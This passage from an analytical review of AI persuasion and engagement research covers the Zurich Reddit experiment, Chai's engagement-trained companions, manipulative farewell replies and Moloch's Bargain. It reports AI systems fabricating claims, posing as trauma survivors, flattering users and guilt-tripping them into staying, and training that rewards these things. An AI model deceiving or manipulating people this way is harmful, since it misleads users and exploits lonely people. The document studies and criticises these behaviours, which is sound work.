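The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the moderators' complaint that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation, and had manipulated people who never agreed to take part. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had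 tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. They also said, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, that the ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again.

The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. They apologized for breaking the rules but considered the subject important enough to justify it. They also noted that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. That is true, but those people did not ask to hear from invented personas, including one presented as a rape victim.

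The university at first defended the study, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. In Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a spokeswoman later said that the ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging in April 2024. The committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university formally warned the principal investigator, and the committee said it planned stricter reviews and would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

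Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologized again and permanently stopped using the dataset. They withdrew public access to the draft, though Retraction Watch kept a copy. The delta rates therefore come from an unpublished summary that the researchers have abandoned.

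### Persuasion and accuracy under controlled conditions

Much better evidence comes from three experiments with 76,977 consenting participants in the UK, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 and then rated it again after the experimental task. In the main condition, the task was a text conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade the participant. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group. They also used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

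They tested two ways of training small and large Llama models to persuade. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, much as the Zurich researchers had done with delta-winning comments. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

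| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
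| Telling the large Llama model to fabricate information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The first two rows help explain the Zurich result. In both studies, imitating successful examples did little or nothing to increase persuasion. The reward model was trained on conversations that had changed minds and others that had not, so it could learn to tell them apart. Personalization also had little effect here, adding about 0.4 points.

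The reward model worked at least partly by choosing replies with more information. It raised the number of checkable claims by about 1.15 per conversation, and across prompts each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. Because the reward model predicted only changes in belief, a persuasive false claim could score as well as a true one. The loss of accuracy was therefore drift in the strict sense, though the loss was small.

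Accuracy fell further when several methods were combined. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. With these combinations, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, up from 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, up from 16%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

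### Optimization, prompts or missing constraints

Training on deltas can't be the only source of the false identities on Reddit. About a third of the comments probably came from the fine-tuned model. Even if all of those claimed an identity, at least one in seven of the remaining comments must have done so too, because 42.9% of all comments did.

Fine-tuning may still have contributed. When a real survivor's story wins a delta, a model trained on it can learn to write similar stories, which are false because the model has had no such experience. The tournament may also have favoured drafts that claimed personal experience. To test these possibilities, researchers would need to know which condition produced each comment and compare each winning draft with the 15 rejected ones.

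According to Jaidka and Ahmed, public disclosures indicate that the researchers told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations. This made the models more likely to pose as a trauma counselor, though it didn't instruct them to. The lack of a constraint against false identities is the easiest cause to establish, because the researchers say they reviewed every comment before posting it. A person could have stopped the fiction, as with Emily Hart's nursing career. The reviewers were looking for harmful content and evidently did not count a false identity as harmful.

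Figures from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that prompts and the developers' own training contributed more to false claims than the reward model did. Asking the March 2025 GPT-4o for facts and evidence reduced its accuracy about seven times as much as the reward model reduced the accuracy of the Llama models. But nobody had asked for false facts, and instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims. If so, requiring accuracy need not reduce persuasion much.

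*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a constraint. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points and 22.8% of the model's relevant claims were false. With a prompt that required accurate arguments, belief rose by only 4.6 points and 5.9% of the claims were false. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. The accuracy requirement therefore made the model less persuasive, but mostly when it argued for false conclusions. Belief in the theories still rose under the requirement, which shows that a model can also mislead with selected truths.

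In their last experiment, they allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6% of the time, Grok 4 82.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 40.7%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. None of these models had been trained on the participants' reactions, so the differences came from what each developer had built in.

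Readers are unlikely to supply the missing check on accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This is a serious weakness in the delta as a training signal, because a user's reason for awarding one can be clear and honest but rest on an invented fact.

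The same experiments give stronger support to the Zurich claim that AI can out-argue people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

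*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reused the prompt for facts and evidence with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model moved opinions by 12.6 points on 60 issues where shifts had been relatively large in the *Science* experiments.

They also tested disclosure on 1,500 UK adults. With a label identifying the chatbot as AI, the shift was 13.1 points, which was not meaningfully different from the shift without one. It fell to 6.3 when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group had recognized the chatbot as AI, even without a label. The Zurich researchers wrote that r/changemyview users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, so most of those users would have learned something new from even a simple label.

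## Companion characters trained on conversation length: Chai

The companion app Chai tunes its characters on whether users keep typing, which people do without thinking about it, whereas a Reddit user has to decide to award a delta. Chai's users chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional figures, and can create their own characters. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer*, the founder, William Beauchamp, recalled that nobody wanted his early bots for news and recipes. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He also noticed that people loved getting compliments from the AI.

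### How Chai turned conversations into a score

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) published Chai's method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

Paying people to rank replies would have been slow, and raters find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. The researchers used pseudo-labels instead, which are labels that software derives from users' behaviour. They tried three kinds:

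- **Continuation:** a reply counts as good if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it. If *K* is 1, only the last reply in a conversation counts as bad.
- **Retry:** a reply counts as bad if the user presses the button for a new version.
- **Stars:** a reply counts as good if the user gives it enough stars, out of four.

The first two are far more plentiful than the third. In a blog post about the method, Chai Research reported 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them and rated 1%, which comes to about 14 million retries a day but only 700,000 ratings.

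The researchers then trained a reward model, based on the much smaller GPT-2, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. Chai generated four drafts of each reply and used the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-*n* selection.

If a user says goodnight and the character answers "sleep well", that answer is usually the last reply, so the continuation label marks it as bad. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to give polite farewells low scores, a side effect the paper does not discuss. The labels also don't distinguish a user who left out of boredom from one who left because dinner was ready.

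### How best-of-*n* selection shifts the replies

Selection of this kind favours any trait that goes with longer conversations, and romance is a plausible example. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to flirt, but the correlation is enough for selection to favour romance.

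Suppose one draft in five is romantic. The reward model gives each draft a random score between 0 and 1 for its other qualities, and adds 0.2 if the draft is romantic. Only romantic drafts can score above 1, and a fifth of them do, which is 4% of all drafts.

With four drafts, the chance that at least one scores above 1 is about 15% (1 − 0.96⁴), and the top scorer is then always romantic. In the other 85% of cases, the top scorer is romantic about a fifth of the time, because one in five drafts is romantic at any score between 0.2 and 1. So about 32% of the replies users see are romantic (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2).

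| Drafts per reply | Romantic share of the replies users see |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 16 | 58% |

One in five of the chatbot's own drafts is still romantic. But in a real conversation, the chosen reply becomes part of the text the chatbot continues, and language models tend to imitate earlier turns. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with emojis in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's AI characters. They hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was picking up emoji use from the conversations in its training prompts.

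### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai evaluated its reward models in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. When a reward model set a new record on this measure, the researchers ran a longer test on groups of at least 10,000 new users and tracked how many were still using the app up to 30 days later.

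The paper's main results are gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention, but they come from different tests. In the test with the large retention gain, conversations became only 16.8% longer. The retention figure is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users were still active on day 30 without the reward model, about 13 would be with it.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
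|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two are too close to rank, but the first is clearly the lowest. Conversation length was meant to be a quick substitute for retention, but on this evidence it was a rough one.

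Star ratings were even less useful. About 84% of them were four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points).

Chai ran all these tests itself, and the paper is unfinished in places, with an "X%" where a result should be. It reports only engagement, not how the winning drafts differed from the rejected ones or whether the extra conversation left users better or worse off.

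### What Chai has done since

Chai has since changed this system. According to the timeline on Chai Research's website, the company began training the chatbot itself in May 2023, using reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". That December, Chai also raised the number of drafts from four to eight.

According to the timeline, GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, raised engagement by 15% in March 2025. In November 2025, the company started training larger models with the stated goal of increasing revenue and screen time. It deployed two models with 235 billion parameters in December and reported that both measures rose by 25%. On its news page, Chai Research also describes using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The company puts its 2026 revenue at $70 million a year.

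None of these figures comes with a method or a margin of error, and the December gain could be due entirely to the larger models. The figures do show what the company was aiming for.

Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai has 5,000 users rate each new model, which had cut the wait for a test result from 30 days to about three hours. A test this short can identify a boring model, but it will miss any effect that takes weeks to appear.

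*Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), a company press release from July, reports that Beauchamp believed the app's latest version was the safest the company had released, with significant improvements. The app was under review for Apple's App Store at the time.

### Drift that can be traced to training

To show that training caused a change, researchers have to compare models that differ only in the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison at Meta. The signal was the heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot attached to about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

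| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The models learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after the user said hello. Both heart-trained models also ended their replies with follow-up questions about half as often as the baseline.

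Training on conversation length should have the opposite effect, leading to more questions and fewer goodbyes. There is some second-hand support for this in a summary on the site VoiceRank of *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored. The summary mentions AI trained for engagement that began ending every message with a question, but it gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether this happened in Chai's own app.

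Nie and colleagues followed 15 versions of Meta's characters, which the company developed to increase engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. Across all 15, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Many things changed between versions, so these results are weaker evidence about the signal's effect than the heart experiment.

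Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The replies were also full of emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

They also decided not to use predictions of user behaviour directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. One reason was that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained on that feedback learns to flatter. They still use these predictions to help choose training examples.

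The closest successor to Chai's experiment is *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict 39 features of users' later behaviour and used different combinations of these predictions to choose the best of four drafts. To avoid exposing vulnerable people to bad combinations, they tested each one on simulated users. A separate model predicted from each conversation whether the user would come back.

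Selecting drafts only for how likely the user was to agree with the chatbot raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points. That was 95% of the gain from a balanced combination of 26 features, and almost twice the gain from selecting for predicted return. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret these changes as people disclosing less, and call the result sycophancy.

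Selecting for longer user messages had the opposite effect. Expressions of distress rose by 2.4 points and predicted retention fell by 1.08. The transcripts showed users ruminating. Longer messages are not the same as longer conversations, so this is only indirect evidence about Chai.

The simulations are better at ranking the combinations than at predicting the size of their effects, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Only a model trained on the balanced combination was tested on real users, with about 6,700 people in each group. It raised the share who came back after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insight, but the test did not measure whether their symptoms improved.

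An experiment with real people supports the finding about agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the AI they would most like to keep talking to. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another AI to give the most useful advice as their reason. An operator that selects for continued conversation would therefore tend to get a sycophantic character, even if it did not intend to.

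### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A user's wishes and a company's interest in a longer session conflict most obviously when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three datasets and in more than half of the longest ones.

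They then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed to need the user, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

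| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.

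To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange with an invented company's app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

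| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

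All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's "up to 14×" can only refer to messages, since time spent rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. The hint made participants curious, and anger explained part of the increase in messages for all five tactics, but enjoyment was not why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many participants were just being polite.

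The replies differed most in how they affected people's intention to quit. Replies that used restraint, claimed need or demanded an answer made people much more inclined to quit. The hint kept people longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit, so a company tracking session length and stated intentions would see no reason to avoid it. But each person in the last experiment read only one such message, and a character that had "one more thing" to say every evening might become irritating.

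These experiments show how the messages affect users, but not why the apps send them. The researchers scripted the replies, so training played no part in the effect. In the commercial apps, such replies could come from training on engagement, from instructions written by the company or a character's creator, or from the fiction that language models learn from, where clingy lovers are common.

Chai doesn't fit the first explanation well. It has said publicly that it trained a model to make sessions less likely to end, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The others may train on similar signals without disclosing it, and the audit tested only the fifth reply in a new conversation. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without a reward for continuation, then send both versions the same goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues plausibly attribute Flourish's clean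 result to its focus on wellness, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in many other ways.

### Loneliness and dependence

Randomized trials have so far found little evidence that using a companion for a few weeks makes people dependent. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use. Heavy use may have caused this, but lonely people may also have used it more.

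In another trial, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is probably the same trial as in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared Replika with games over three weeks. The participants chatted because the researchers had asked them to, so the result may not apply to people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours.

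Longer studies have to follow people who chose these apps themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The study corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, and excluding the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots did not change the result. Because the study was not an experiment, something else, such as an illness or a move to a new city, could have reduced both users' contact with people and their well-being.

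The companies argue that their products help. Beauchamp said that too much Instagram can leave people feeling sad and lonely, whereas with an AI "you feel like you actually have a friend". Slingshot AI's researchers argue more specifically that a mental health app can only help people who come back to it, and they cite an analysis in which Ash users who engaged more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. Like the correlation between heavy use and loneliness, this one may not be causal, because people who are already getting better may find it easier to keep using the app.

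## Language models trained on audience choices: Moloch's Bargain and Meta's advertising model

Chai needed millions of conversations to train its reward models. Simulating the audience with a language model makes approval data affordable for a small research project. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou used simulated audiences to train models that wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The trained models won more votes, and most of them also produced more misleading or harmful text. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traced the title to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, who used the biblical god Moloch to name competition that leaves everybody worse off.

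Researchers at Meta had already trained an advertising model on the clicks of Facebook users and tested it on nearly 35,000 advertisers. Their study had a real audience but measured only success, so it complements El and Zou's, which measured harm with an artificial audience.

### Training on simulated votes

Each task started from a source text: a product listing, a congressional candidate's biography or a news article. The prompts asked for persuasive writing that stayed true to the source. The social media prompt, for example, asked for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

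El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each task had 1,024 training items, and the model wrote a pair of messages for each item. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then played 20 personas. Each persona gave its thoughts and picked the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. This produced 20,480 choices per task at almost no cost.

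In the simpler method, called rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most personas chose. In simplified notation, the loss is

L_RFT = − average of log π(*m*⁺ | *a*)

where *a* is the source text, *m*⁺ is the winning message and π is the probability the model gives it. Training lowers the loss by making winning messages more likely. The losing message does not appear in the formula, so this method has the same weakness as the Zurich researchers' fine-tuning on delta-winning comments. Doublespeed may do something similar if it really trains on its best posts.

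The second method, text feedback, adds a term for the personas' reasons:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ × average of log π(*t* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

Here *t* is what a persona thought about the two messages, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and λ sets how much this term counts. The model is therefore trained both to write winning messages and to predict what the audience will think of a pair.

### Results in absolute terms

El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version. They report an "excess win rate", the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeds 50%. Qwen trained with text feedback scored 7.5 on social media, so it won 57.5% of the choices. El and Zou call this a 7.5% engagement boost in the abstract, but each persona had to like one of the two posts, so the result doesn't measure how many more likes a post would get from people who can scroll past both.

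Moloch's Bargain measured harm by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions, called probes, about each message. The "disinformation" probe tested only whether a text contained numbers missing from the source, so it would miss false statements without numbers and flag correct figures from elsewhere.

| Task and probe | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
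| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: unsupported numbers | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
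| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The share of flagged messages rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the increases were small. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" in the abstract means that the share of Llama's sales pitches flagged as deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The untrained model's rate ranged from 1.76% to 2.54% over three runs.

The largest figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts. If the test set had 1,024 posts, which would fit these percentages, the counts would be about 17 and 49. On the same task, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, even though it won more votes than before.

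The abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs in two of the three tasks:

| Claim in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales +6.3%, deceptive marketing +14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | +5.7% |
| Votes +4.9%, disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +26.2% and +8.5% |
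| Engagement +7.5%, disinformation +188.6%, harmful encouragement +16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | The same |

Correct pairing would more than halve the harm reported for sales, and would raise one of the election figures and lower the other. The abstract in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, repeats all the original numbers.

A professional editor commenting on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6% figure, and El and Zou's second experiment supports the complaint. They repeated the training with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a short biography. With text feedback, Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers was again 4.79%, but the increase was only 77.4% because the untrained model had scored 2.70% instead of 1.66%. The change of audience can't have caused that difference,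 since the untrained model had not learned from either audience. The rise is probably real, but the rate either nearly tripled or less than doubled, depending on which measurement of the untrained model one uses.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

The simplest explanation, that personas preferred posts with invented numbers and the model copied the winners, is probably incomplete. If 1.66% of posts contain an unsupported number, about 3.3% of random pairs include at least one such post, so at most about 3.3% of winning posts could contain one. Qwen ended at 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. Starting from the higher baseline of 2.70%, selection could produce 4.8%, but only if posts with unsupported numbers beat posts without them about 90% of the time.

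One of El and Zou's examples suggests another explanation. A news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave at least 78 deaths and 180 injuries. After text feedback, it gave 80 deaths. The audience may have liked specific posts, and a model that writes more specific posts has more chances to get a number wrong. This would resemble the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found in political persuasion. One could test this explanation by counting all the numbers in the posts and checking whether the share of wrong ones had changed.

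The sales task produced a comparable example. The untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. Rejection fine-tuning added the phrase "high-quality materials", and text feedback added a claim that the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. A persona comparing two pitches can't penalize an invented detail like this because it has no watch case to examine.

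The direction of drift also depends on the model. Llama started with far more unsupported numbers than Qwen, but the two ended with about the same amount. Llama's count fell and Qwen's rose with the same kind of audience, so a preference for unsupported numbers can't fully explain the drift.

Moloch's Bargain tested each trained model against its untrained version or the version trained by the other method, so the experiment did not include the race to the bottom that the title suggests. In such a race, a competitor that lost customers to exaggerated claims would exaggerate too, and the process would repeat. Researchers could simulate this by training two models in turn, each against the other's latest version. This would also show whether honest messages become more valuable once everyone exaggerates.

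### The human test and the probes

El and Zou tested whether the gains from simulated audiences held with real people. They recruited 40 participants, of whom 38 passed attention checks, and showed each about half of 49 pairs of product descriptions. Each pair had one description from the untrained model and one from the trained model. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9 points in simulation.

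This is good evidence that sales pitches tuned on gpt-4o-mini's choices also appeal to people. The statistics somewhat understate the uncertainty, because El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair. On that assumption, the margin of error is 3.2 points. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the margin would be 5.4 points, and the result would barely exclude an even split.

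The test doesn't show that people reward deception. Llama trained with text feedback made the matching 5.9-point gain, and it misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches. At that rate, 49 pitches would include one or two misrepresentations, so the model must have won most of its extra votes with honest pitches. El and Zou did not run a human test for elections or social media, where the reported harms were larger.

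To check the probes, they also labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each question. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 88. It did worst on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of ten cases. On the other four questions, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.9.

Ten harmless examples per question are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate would matter here. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one harmless post in a hundred, those errors would account for more than half of Qwen's initial 1.66%. A change in writing style that made such errors slightly more common could then look like a large relative increase in disinformation.

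### How well models stand in for audiences

Two of the biographies El and Zou give as examples from the main audience belong to film characters: Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter Shakespearean actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona was supposed to choose between smartwatches, or between candidates for Congress, as that character would.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that simple demographic personas predicted people's behaviour better than detailed customer profiles in tests on real engagement with companies' tweets and real clicks on marketing emails. El and Zou's demographic audience is closer to the simple kind, although they drew its attributes at random. It may therefore be the more realistic of their audiences, and the evidence for harm is weaker with it. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but harm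 rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation still increased on average, while disinformation in elections did not and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Role-play can also add biases. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research showing that assigning a persona to a model can amplify toxicity and stereotypes. If gpt-4o-mini plays a rural voter as a caricature, a campaign model trained on that simulated voter's choices will learn to appeal to the caricature.

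Real Facebook users click on 3% of the advertisements they see and scroll past the rest. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) points out that someone interested in a product may still ignore an advertisement for it because they have learned to look past banners. A simulation that forces a choice between two messages leaves out the competition for attention, which may reward outrage and exaggeration more than careful comparison does. In this respect, El and Zou may have underestimated the harm.

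But El and Zou note that real people may also draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which would make the harm smaller. How often they do so probably depends on the subject. A shopper can find out that a watch case isn't silicone when the watch arrives, but a reader of a post about a distant bombing may never learn the correct death toll.

A model trained on simulated people can also learn behavior that earns approval from the simulator but not from real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarizes evidence that models playing users are more predictable and cooperative than real users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how simulated users may agree with a model's mistakes, which training can then reinforce. The human test makes it unlikely that El and Zou's sales gains came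 only from quirks of gpt-4o-mini, but the gains on the other two tasks might have.

### Stronger training and real votes

The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning, which optimizes much harder than a single round of imitating winners. It trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check whether the prosecutor had invented any. After three rounds of argument, another model playing a juror gave a probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for the correct format.

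With a sceptical juror, who started at a probability of 0.1, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gain rose from 0.37 to 0.86 over 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated claims in simulated conversations about house viewings and nutrition, on which they had not trained. This drift is much stronger than El and Zou found, and it is easier to verify because the evidence was fixed. However, the same model served as both juror and judge, and no humans were used as jurors.

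Wei and colleagues also compared 8,800 attempts at persuasion to see which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. The tactics most strongly associated with success included false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their belief, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. As with Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, honesty didn't count towards the score.

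The training also made the models worse at recognizing fabrications as false, so not all the false claims were deliberate deception. Teaching them to recognize fabrications brought their accuracy close to 100%, but they used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Instructions listing the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.

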